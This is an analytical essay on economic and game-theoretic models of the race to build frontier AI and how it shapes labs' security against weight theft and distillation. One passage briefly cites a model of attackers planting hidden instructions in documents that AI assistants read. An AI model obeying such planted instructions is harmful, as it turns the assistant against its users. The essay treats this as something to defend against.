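"Reward" can mean the size of the prize, the gap between what the first and second developers get, or how much a small gain in speed improves the chance of winning. One can be larger while another is smaller. A market worth 100, where the winner gets 60 and the runner-up 40, offers a bigger prize than a market worth 50 that goes entirely to the winner. But the runner-up gets only 20 less than the winner in the bigger market, compared with 50 less in the smaller one, so developers in the bigger market have less reason to skip precautions.

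### The gap matters more than the size

Armstrong and colleagues express all payoffs as fractions of the prize, so its size isn't a variable in their model. Adding it doesn't change the result. Suppose the prize is worth *P* and nobody knows any capabilities. If a developer cuts protection by a small amount, ε, it raises its expected payoff by ε × *Pse*/μ through speed and lowers it by ε × *P*/*n* through the added risk of theft. *P* cancels when the two are set equal, so protection is still μ/(*en*). A prize a thousand times larger multiplies both the gain from speed and the loss from a ruinous theft by a thousand.

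The model represents the gap with *e*. With five developers and a μ of 1, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 cuts protection from 0.4 to 0.2. The table shows the winner's average protection in all three versions of the model.

| *e* | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

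The parameter μ represents the effect of speed on who wins. When no developer knows any capabilities, including its own, halving μ lowers protection as much as doubling *e* does.

A bigger prize can still lower protection indirectly. If coming second is always worth 5 and the prize grows from 10 to 50, *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and protection among five developers falls from 0.4 to about 0.22. The prize also matters if part of the loss is fixed. In the game between two labs, theft cost a fast lab 2 regardless of the prize, and speed raised its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Going fast therefore paid whenever the prize was above about 6.7. (A larger prize may also mean a larger loss to theft, which would weaken this effect.)

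Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause commits developers to donating much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added one to the basic model to study its effect on safety. The clause works by narrowing the gap between the rewards for winning and losing, so the result should apply to security if the basic model does.

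Suppose *e* is 1, all capabilities are public and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so its protection is 0.3. Both developers then agree to donate half the prize if they win, and each values a donated prize at 60% of one it keeps. A successful winner gets 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.3 from the half it donates, or 0.8 in total. The loser gets 0.3 from the donated half instead of nothing. Losing is now 62.5% as bad as a disaster, so the leader can raise its protection to 0.48 without tempting the laggard to overtake it.

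The leader gains too, as its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.38 (0.48 × 0.8). If it donated about 80% of the prize, it could choose full protection and would expect a payoff of about 0.68. Bova and colleagues found that whenever a clause can benefit the leader, the leader prefers the smallest pledge that brings full safety.

Developers may be even more willing to sign an agreement to donate the prize before they know who is ahead. In the two-developer baseline, each expects a payoff of 1/6 of the prize, because the leader's protection averages 1/3 and each has an even chance of leading. Both would agree to donate the entire prize if they valued the donation at more than a sixth of the prize.

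The profit-sharing clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it works only if the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues warn that a developer with such large profits might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause also does little about rivals who want military or political power, and an agreement between labs doesn't give a state that steals their models any reason to stop.

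### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan distinguishes two reasons for labs to race. One is the prize for arriving before rivals. The other is that a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab, but each lab counts only its own share of that loss when it decides how fast to go.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means that labs run dangerous models for longer.

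Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, before counting the added danger. Getting the money sooner accounts for 0.25% and better odds of winning for 2.5%. But the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by 8.25 points, three times the payoff it gives up. If a common rule delays every lab by a month, no lab gains on its rivals and the industry counts all the danger, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay.

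| Reasons to race | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting the research share into the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

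Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. Removing the contest closes 91% of this gap if it is done first, but only 39% if labs already count all the danger they cause. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

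The result also depends on how dangerous it is to race at full speed. If the probability of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so the shared hazard accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does.

These figures describe a scenario based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, from which Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three labs. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 69 months are calculated from these inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed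 takeoff.

The prize has a large effect in this model because labs also have a business that survives if they lose the race. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times as much as that business (an *e* of 0.75). If the two are worth the same (an *e* of 0.5), labs put 8% of their compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If the prize is worth nine times as much (an *e* of 0.9), they put in 95%, the model's maximum, and the probability is 81%. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning also lowers the research share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%.

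Adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs use 11% of their compute for capability research and take about 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four or five labs use 95% and take less than 15 months, and the probability rises to 81%. If each lab adds its own danger, instead of the total staying fixed, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated for one to five labs.

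Every lab in the model puts 5% of its compute into safety and can't change that share, so these results don't show labs cutting security to win. If labs could choose, they would move the compute they use to serve customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. The results matter for security only because they show how fast the race goes. A lab that starts preparing for SL5 at the beginning of an 18-month race probably won't finish in time, but it would have several years to spare in a 69-month race.

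### When a shared loss stops mattering

The labs in Gan's model take into account part of the shared danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a case in which the danger does not affect the decision to move first.

Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other go first. Suppose deploying costs 10 and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first player takes the whole prize. If it isn't, both lose 100. Going first is worth half the prize, minus 50 for the expected loss from disaster and 10 for the cost of deploying. Going second is worth −50. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so a player prefers to go first whenever half the prize is more than the cost of deploying, which here means a prize above 20.

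Considered on its own, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120. When the prize is between 20 and 120, the players race to deploy even though deployment has a negative expected value, as firms also do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, deployment would be worthwhile only for a prize above 1,020, but the players would still race for any prize above 20.

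The size of the prize matters because only the fixed cost of 10 deters the players. Sharing the prize slows them down. If the second player gets 40% of it, going first is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 100.

A player that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives the rival's system only a 40% chance of being safe, its expected loss from letting the rival go first is 60, and it prefers to deploy first if the prize is anything above zero. Similarly, a lab that trusts its own security more than its rivals' could see that trust as a reason to race, even if racing weakened its security.

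The shared loss cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway and a disaster hurts both players equally. Theft often hurts the victim more than its rival. If the first player also loses 40 that the rival doesn't when it deploys unsafely, for instance because thieves resell its model, going first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 60 instead of 20.

### Short races and long races

A prize may have little effect on behaviour if it is far in the future. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compared short and long races in a model where developers copy strategies that have earned more, instead of working out an equilibrium.

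In one model, two developers compete for an income of 4 per round and a final prize of 10,000. Careful developers pay 1 per round for precautions. Careless ones pay nothing and move 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Spread over a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the income, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01 per round. With a 60% risk of a setback, careless developers take over in the short race and careful ones in the long race.

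In a short race, two careless developers share the same prize as two careful ones but win it 1.5 times as fast. Both would do better with precautions if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a careless developer takes the entire prize from a careful one, so precautions spread only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers skip precautions even though they would all be better off taking them. Han and colleagues found that this range grows when more developers compete.

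Once the prize is far larger than the income along the way, making it even larger changes neither threshold. Reducing careless developers' speed advantage also does little to help. If they were only 10% faster, everyone would be better off with precautions when the risk is above 9%, but precautions would still spread only when it is above about 70%, because even a slight speed advantage decides who gets the prize.

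Inspections have much more effect in a long race. A careless developer loses its income for each round in which an inspector catches it. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that a 50% chance of getting caught each round is enough to make taking precautions the winning strategy in a very long race, even if setbacks never happen. The same inspections have little effect in a short race. If this carries over to security, the threat of losing customers after a failed security audit might discipline a lab that expects to sell AI for decades, but not one that expects to win everything within two years.

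Long races can also make developers too cautious. If setbacks are unlikely and inspections are frequent, the careful strategy prevails even though everyone might earn more by moving faster.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which would need an enforced rule to solve. Others think each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, in which case good inspections might be enough.

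Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that it can be either. In their RAND study, two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risks. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

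(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the effect of speed on who wins, multiplied by the gap between the rewards for first and second place. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both *A* and *B* leaves the left side unchanged. If the cost is larger than the left side, the race is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both keep to the normal pace and a worse one where both accelerate.

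The game between two labs shows how much it matters who bears the loss. In that game, *A* is 10, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.2, so the left side is 3. Suppose going fast causes a loss of 4. The table gives one lab's payoffs when each lab bears only the loss it causes, and when both labs lose 4 if either goes fast.

| | Rival is secure | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss only: secure | 5 | 2 |
| Own loss only: fast | 4 | 1 |
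| Shared loss: secure | 5 | −2 |
| Shared loss: fast | 4 | 1 |

As before, being secure is always better if each lab bears only its own loss of 4. If the loss is shared, a lab wants to be secure only if its rival is secure too, because it suffers the loss anyway when the rival goes fast. Theft causes both individual and shared losses, so a lab whose individual loss is large enough may choose to be secure even if its rival goes fast.

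Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI seems far off and the normal pace brings better returns in the meantime. Suppose accelerating would bring a net gain of 1 if AGI arrived this round. If the chance of that is 10%, the normal pace has to bring at least 0.11 more than accelerating in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring at least 1 more. As in Han and colleagues' model, caution becomes harder to sustain as the prize gets closer.

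*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who takes catastrophe seriously. In its model, neither side gains or loses if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either wins the race or loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Building alone is better than a mutual pause only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad the disaster would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. Above that limit, each side would rather pause if the other does.

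A bigger prize raises this limit. If winning were worth twice as much and the disaster were just as bad, the limit would rise from 10% to about 18%, making a prisoner's dilemma more likely. One commenter objected that winning might be worth more than the post assumes, for example to a leader who hopes that AI will greatly extend human life.

The post quotes two writers who think an agreement wouldn't hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, which makes breaking out of a treaty too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%, because a side that stays out can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. The post responds that fear of losing makes a side build if it expects its rival to build, but gives it no reason to build if it is sure the rival won't. The difficulty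 is then verifying that the rival has stopped.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. A lab in such a race would have to defend its work against sabotage as well as copying.

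Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens if a developer holds back. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, in the blog post a joint pause means nobody builds superintelligence, and in Abraham and colleagues' study someone always reaches AGI. The last assumption fits security best, because two labs that both protect their models can still finish the race. Whether they face a prisoner's dilemma depends on the gap between first and second place, the speed they would gain by cutting security, and the share of the damage from theft that would fall on them.

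## What do the models leave out about theft?

In the basic race model, a theft leaves every developer with nothing. In reality, theft moves value from one party to another. The victim may keep much of its business, while the thief gets a model without paying to develop it. A rival developer gains if it is the thief or if the thief passes the model on to it.

### Published models of espionage

No published model seems to describe an AI race in which developers choose how well to protect their weights and rivals can steal them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge until it overtakes the leader, which can't pay to stop the leak. However, economists have modelled spying in ordinary research races.

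*Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models a race between two firms in which the first to bring a product to market takes the whole reward. The product depends on a breakthrough that only firm A can make and no patent can protect. Firm B could turn the breakthrough into a product, but has to steal it first. At the start, B pays for a chance to plant a bug or an insider that reveals everything A learns, and A can't detect this.

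A loses only part of its expected payoff if B steals its breakthrough. If A develops the product alone after the breakthrough, its expected payoff is (λπ − *c*)/(*r* + λ), where π is the reward, λ is the rate at which A finishes, *c* is its running cost and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. If B has stolen the breakthrough, B's rate is added to the denominator. When both firms' rates equal *r*, the denominator rises from 2*r* to 3*r*, so A keeps two thirds of its expected payoff.

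In this model, A can't buy protection against spying, so it can only respond by doing less research. It gives up sooner if it thinks B is probably listening. A bigger reward makes the breakthrough worth more to A, but it also makes B spy harder. The table shows both effects in a numerical example from the paper, with percentages calculated from its formulas.

| Reward | Chance that B infiltrates A | A gives up when it thinks the chance that the breakthrough is possible has fallen to |
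|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 3% | 39% |
| 1.9 | 31% | 37% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 39% |

A persists longer when the reward rises from 1.65 to 1.9, but gives up earlier when the reward rises further, because A expects to share the result with a spy. For AI, this suggests that a bigger reward can make theft more likely even if no developer lowers its protection.

Chen and colleagues also found that A does more research when the threat of theft comes from an independent hacker rather than from B. The hacker sells to whichever firm bids more, at the price the other firm would have paid. When B is the higher bidder, the hacker earns less from the secret than B would have gained by stealing it, so the hacker puts less effort into spying than B would. This result requires the hacker to sell to only one firm. A thief with a file of model weights could sell it many times, and a state that stole it might not want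 to sell it at all.

In another version, B can break in only once and has to choose when. If it breaks in too early, there is nothing to steal, and if it waits too long, A has already launched the product. A slows its research while a break-in is likely, then returns to full speed. The threat delays A's research but doesn't reduce the total amount.

Two other papers let both firms do research. *Strategic investment in information security of firms* (Kawashige, 2011) comes closer to the choice facing AI labs, because two competing firms decide how much to spend on research and on stopping leaks to each other. The model has an equilibrium in which firms spend something on security but less than the maximum. *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races* (Stupak, 2023) found that when competitors can hack each other, total investment may rise or fall, and the final product may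 even be better. Neither paper has the winner-takes-most prize and the loss of speed that make protection such a disadvantage in the basic race model.

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2016 model by Emeric Henry and Francisco Ruiz-Aliseda in which firms pay to keep a secret and outsiders pay to steal it. An outsider that obtains the secret then has a reason to protect it too. Other outsiders wait because they expect to get the secret for free once it eventually loses its protection. Similarly, a developer that stole a rival's weights would probably guard its copy.

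### An extension in which theft moves value

The following extension, worked out here rather than taken from a published paper, adds such transfers to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. After a theft, the winner keeps a share θ of the prize and each loser gets a share φ. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Outcome | Winner gets | Each other developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 1 − *e* |
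| Theft | θ | φ |

Suppose nobody knows any capabilities, so all *n* developers choose the same protection, *s*. Winning is then worth *s* + (1 − *s*)θ on average, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)φ. The difference between them is

*se* + (1 − *s*)(θ − φ)

As in the basic model, a developer that cuts its protection by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its gain is ε/μ times the difference above. The cut also makes a theft more likely by ε in the races the developer would have won anyway. It wins with probability 1/*n* and loses 1 − θ in a theft, so the expected cost is ε(1 − θ)/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost and solving for *s* gives

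*s* = [μ(1 − θ)/*n* − (θ − φ)] / [*e* − (θ − φ)]

The formula applies when *e* is larger than θ − φ. Protection is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. If θ and φ are both zero, it becomes the basic formula, μ/(*en*). With μ and *e* both equal to 1, it gives the following levels of protection.

| After a theft | θ | φ | Protection with five developers | With two developers |
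|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Losers gain half, winner keeps nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Winner and losers each get half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Winner keeps half, losers get nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a theft gives each loser half the prize and leaves the winner with nothing, five developers at the old protection of 0.2 would each rather lose, because winning would be worth 0.2 and losing 0.4. They would all raise their protection to 0.47, which makes winning worth more than losing again (0.47 against about 0.27). Even if a theft gave every loser the whole prize, protection would rise only to 0.6.

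If the winner and the losers each get half the prize after a theft, protection falls to 0.1. As in the basic model, the winner is then no better off than the losers, so speed brings an advantage only when no theft happens. But the winner now loses only half the prize, which halves its incentive to prevent theft.

If the winner keeps half the prize after a theft and the losers get nothing, winning is still much better than losing. With no protection at all, each unit of speed is worth 0.5 and adds only 0.1 to expected losses, so developers give up all their protection. This happens once the winner can keep a sixth of the prize if there are five developers, or a third if there are two.

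Protection therefore depends heavily on who the thief is. If a criminal gang or a state outside the race takes a copy, the winner may keep most of its customers while the other developers gain nothing, so the model predicts no protection. A rival that steals for itself raises only its own φ. If a theft gives half the prize to just one of four losers, chosen at random, φ averages 0.125 and protection is about 0.29 when the winner keeps nothing.

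In Chen and colleagues' figures, two equally fast firms each get two thirds of what A would have earned alone. Setting θ and φ to 2/3 gives a protection of about 0.17 with two developers, compared with 0.5 when a theft ruins everyone.

The predicted collapse in protection depends on developers not knowing how far ahead they are. When all capabilities are public, a leader can always choose protection equal to its lead, because even a laggard with no protection couldn't overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses protection of 0.47 if losers gain half and the winner keeps nothing, and 0.2 in each of the other three cases in the table.

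### How much would a thief gain?

Stolen technology can be valuable to the thief. In a 2020 paper summarised by the think tank ITIF (2022), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson found that the productivity gap between East and West Germany would have been wider without East German industrial espionage. ITIF adds that covert efforts brought fewer breakthroughs than direct research.

For AI, the gain from theft also depends on how many chips the thief has. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs stop growing but running a model takes 100 times as much computing. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the training cost, a small part of the total. If training were 10% of the cost of building and using a model, the thief would still have to pay the other 90%. φ would be small for a rival with few chips, and larger for one that had the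 chips but couldn't train an equally good model.

### What a lab gains from its own security

In race models, protection slows developers down, whereas the best-known economic model of security spending, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, counts the money spent on it. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) describes that model as a choice of how much to spend to minimise the sum of spending and expected losses.

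Suppose a lab would lose 100 in a theft. The chance of a theft is 50% with no spending on security, and every 10 units of spending halve it. Spending nothing costs the lab 50 on average. Spending 10 costs 35 in total (10 plus an expected loss of 25), spending 20 costs 32.5, and spending 30 costs about 36. The total is lowest when the lab spends about 18, which leaves a 14% chance of theft.

That is 36% of the original expected loss of 50. Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for two families of functions linking spending to the chance of a breach. The families are *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where *v* is the chance of a breach without spending, *z* is the amount spent, and α and β describe how well spending works. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) gives the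 exact limit as 1/*e*, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The example belongs to the second family, where it's easy to see why the limit exists. Each unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk. Let *x* be that share multiplied by the original expected loss. The best spending, as a fraction of the expected loss, is then ln(*x*)/*x*, which can't exceed 37%. In the example, *x* is about 3.5, close to 2.718, where the fraction peaks.

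A very vulnerable lab may rationally spend nothing. If the chance of theft starts at 95% in the same family, the first 10 units of spending lower it only to about 90%. This prevents an expected loss of less than 5 units, so the spending isn't worthwhile. A lab facing a top state attacker could be in this position, where modest defences barely help and it considers strong ones too expensive.

#### When the 37% rule fails

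The limit doesn't hold for every kind of defence. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a tool for planning security budgets, cites a later proof that the limit holds if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra unit of spending removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the unit before it.

The 37% rule fails when each unit of security spending removes the same absolute amount of risk. Suppose a lab can eliminate an expected loss of 50 by spending 40. Each unit prevents a loss of 1.25, so the lab should spend all 40, which is 80% of the expected loss. An isolated network may resemble this case, or be even more extreme, because a half-finished air gap offers little protection. The rule is therefore a poor guide to what a lab should spend on reaching SL5.

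#### Why a bigger prize can raise spending

If a theft costs a lab a fixed share of the prize, a bigger prize means a bigger loss. In the example where every 10 units of security spending halve the risk of theft, the best amounts to spend are as follows.

| Loss from a theft | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 36% | 14% |
| 200 | 28 | 28% | 7% |
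| 1,000 | 51 | 10% | 1.4% |

In the basic race model, a bigger prize raises the value of security, but it also raises the value of speed, and the two effects cancel. The price of a guard or a shielded building doesn't rise with the prize, though, so a lab racing for a bigger prize should spend more money on security. It may still be no more willing to accept approvals and access limits that slow it down.

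Real firms may not respond even to large losses from espionage. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli. They found that espionage damages its victims and that American exports in targeted sectors fall by 60% over a decade. Firms that spies tried and failed to steal from didn't suffer the same damage. Yet Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that firms restricted knowledge sharing in response, for example by patenting less with foreign inventors, and called them "puzzlingly unresponsive". They measured how firms manage innovation, so the firms could still have spent more on computer security.

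#### Harm to outsiders

A lab that cares only about its own profits ignores the harm a theft does to others. Suppose a theft costs the lab 100 and costs other people 900, perhaps because the thief uses the model for cyberattacks. The lab still spends 18 on security, leaving others with an expected loss of about 130. If it counted the full loss of 1,000, it would spend 51, and the expected loss to others would fall to about 13.

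The race formula also leaves out the harm to outsiders from theft, because that harm isn't part of any developer's payoff. A law that made developers pay for the damage would add it to their payoffs, if courts could trace the damage to the theft and the developer could afford to pay.

Some of the possible harm is too large for any lab to pay for. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing games about AI races, in which theft of weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. It ranks such theft among the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race. The games reflect what players and organisers found plausible and don't measure how often such thefts would happen. Still, a lab's own losses would be a poor measure of the damage from a war.

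### Thieves who respond

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, but a thief can try harder when defences improve, or give up if an attack is no longer worthwhile. In a made-up example, a thief values a model at 100 and can launch a small attack for 5 or a large one for 30. The table shows how often each attack succeeds.

| Lab's protection | Small attack succeeds | Large attack succeeds | Thief's best choice | Chance of theft |
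|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 90% | Small attack | 80% |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | Large attack | 80% |
| Strong | 4% | 25% | No attack | 0% |

Medium protection defeats most small attacks, but the thief switches to a large one and succeeds as often as before, so medium protection is never the lab's best choice. Strong protection makes both attacks unprofitable. If a theft costs the lab 60, medium protection costs 10 and strong protection costs 40, the lab's expected costs are 48 with weak protection, 58 with medium and 40 with strong, so it should choose strong protection. If strong protection cost 50 instead, the lab should keep weak protection.

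A state that valued the model at 1,000 would launch the large attack whatever the lab did. Strong protection would still cut the chance of theft from 90% to 25%, but the lab's expected cost would be 55 with strong protection and 54 with weak protection. The more determined thief would therefore lead the lab to choose weak protection.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies this kind of problem for attacks on AI systems in use, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. The defender moves first by paying to find weaknesses before an attack, to repair them after one, or both. The attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan worked out the cheapest combination that makes attacking unprofitable. In some conditions, the defender does best by funding only one of these defenses,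 or neither.

Faster repair can shorten an attack without making it less likely to succeed. This helps when an intruder needs continued access, but it comes too late once a thief has copied the weights. Money spent on preventing weight theft is therefore worth more than the model's general results suggest.

Majumdar and Chavan also calculated how long testing takes to find every weakness in a system that doesn't change, if fixes always work and last. Suppose there are 1,000 weaknesses and each round of testing has at least a 5% chance of finding any given one. By their formula, 231 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of finding them all, which would take more than four years at one round a week. If developers keep adding features, some weakness may remain open at any given time, even though testers eventually find each one.

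A responsive attacker also changes how much a defender should spend in other models. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, far above the 37% limit. It also finds that the spending level given by Gordon and Loeb's model is too low over a broad range of conditions.

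In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. Under some conditions, the attacker's spending first rises as the defender spends more, because there are more defences that the attacker would benefit from defeating. It falls only once the defences are so strong that further effort isn't worthwhile. Bono also argues that organisations will spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to other organisations, and too little on sharing information about attacks. He doesn't derive this last claim formally.

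These results make the single number *s* harder to interpret. A lab chooses its defences, but its chance of theft also depends on how much thieves want the model. If the prize were bigger, a lab could spend more on security and still have a lower *s*.

### Distillation gets around the vault

Guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a September 2026 advisory that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused Chinese companies' development strategy. The companies reportedly spread requests over many accounts and sent them through ordinary access points, cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking.

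The advisory also disputes how cheaply the companies built their models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies claimed that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but didn't say it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

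Limits on outgoing data can protect weights without stopping distillation. Just Security reports that three Chinese labs used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer had 2,000 tokens at four bytes per token, the answers would total about 128 gigabytes. Under a limit of 390 kilobytes per second, transferring 2 terabytes of weights would take about two months, but transferring all those answers would take about four days.

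A distilled model is usually less valuable than the original weights, because the copier has to train its own model and gets only the abilities that appear in the original model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

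*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models how distillation affects a market with one leading firm and one competitor. The competitor buys answers from the leader at the ordinary price, trains a somewhat weaker model on them and sets its own price. The leader can lose customers, but people who found its model too expensive may be able to afford one.

Suppose the leader's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.5. Customers value each unit of quality at anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, so half of them buy it. A competitor then distils a model with a quality of 0.6 and sells it at the best price for that model, 0.15. If the leader keeps its price at 0.5, its share of all potential customers falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the competitor gets 62.5%. The leader loses three quarters of its revenue from these customers, but the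 share of people using either model rises from 50% to 75%.

Sen and colleagues found that a large enough penalty can stop distillation completely if the leader can detect it reliably, with the chance of detection rising as the competitor copies more. The leader can then charge monopoly prices, which hurts customers. The penalty would also have to be enforceable against the competitor, and an American court may have little power over a company in China.

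If detection is unreliable, the leader can distil its own model and undercut the competitor with a cheaper version. This works only if the leader can build and run the cheaper model at a low enough cost. Even the threat may make a competitor copy less. The American agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers could get worse answers by mistake and never find out.

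Distillation can also affect how well developers protect their weights. If losers can distil a successful winner's model, they lose less by coming second, which works like a lower *e* in the basic race model. With five developers, a μ of 1 and no known capabilities, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.8 raises protection from 0.2 to 0.25. But distillation also reduces what the winner earns from an unstolen model, so the winner has less to protect. If rivals can get most of a model's value by distilling it, guarding the weights brings the lab little commercial benefit, even though a thief could still use them to cause serious harm.

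## Does better security calm the race or speed it up?

The race affects how well developers protect their models, which in turn affects the race. Better security helps the leader keep its lead, which gives it time to be careful. It also makes winning more valuable and losing worse, which gives every developer a reason to hurry. And it hides each developer's progress from its rivals, which can calm or alarm them.

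The basic race model can describe these effects if, as in Armstrong and colleagues' version, the precaution is safety and the disaster is an accident. Developers then decide on security against theft before the race, and that security changes the lead, Δ, or enmity, *e*. No published model seems to include all these effects, so the examples below that combine them are hypothetical.

### Theft uses up the leader's time

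Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China has a clear path to competing with the United States unless American labs drastically improve their security. He also thinks every month of the American lead matters for safety, because the risks are greatest in a tight race.

In a scenario from online debates about model theft, developer X has an AI that can do 90% of the work of AI research. At full speed, X needs about four months to train a much better successor and another four to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Its rival, Y, has a fifth as much computing power. If Y steals X's model, each step should take Y about 20 months, but nobody is sure, and X fears that Y could finish in as little as 5 months. If Y can't steal the model, it first needs 12 to 24 months to build one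 as good.

| When Y might reach superintelligence | If it steals the model | If it has to build its own |
|---|---|---|
| X's most cautious estimate | 5 months | 17 months |
| Central estimate | 40 months | 58 months |

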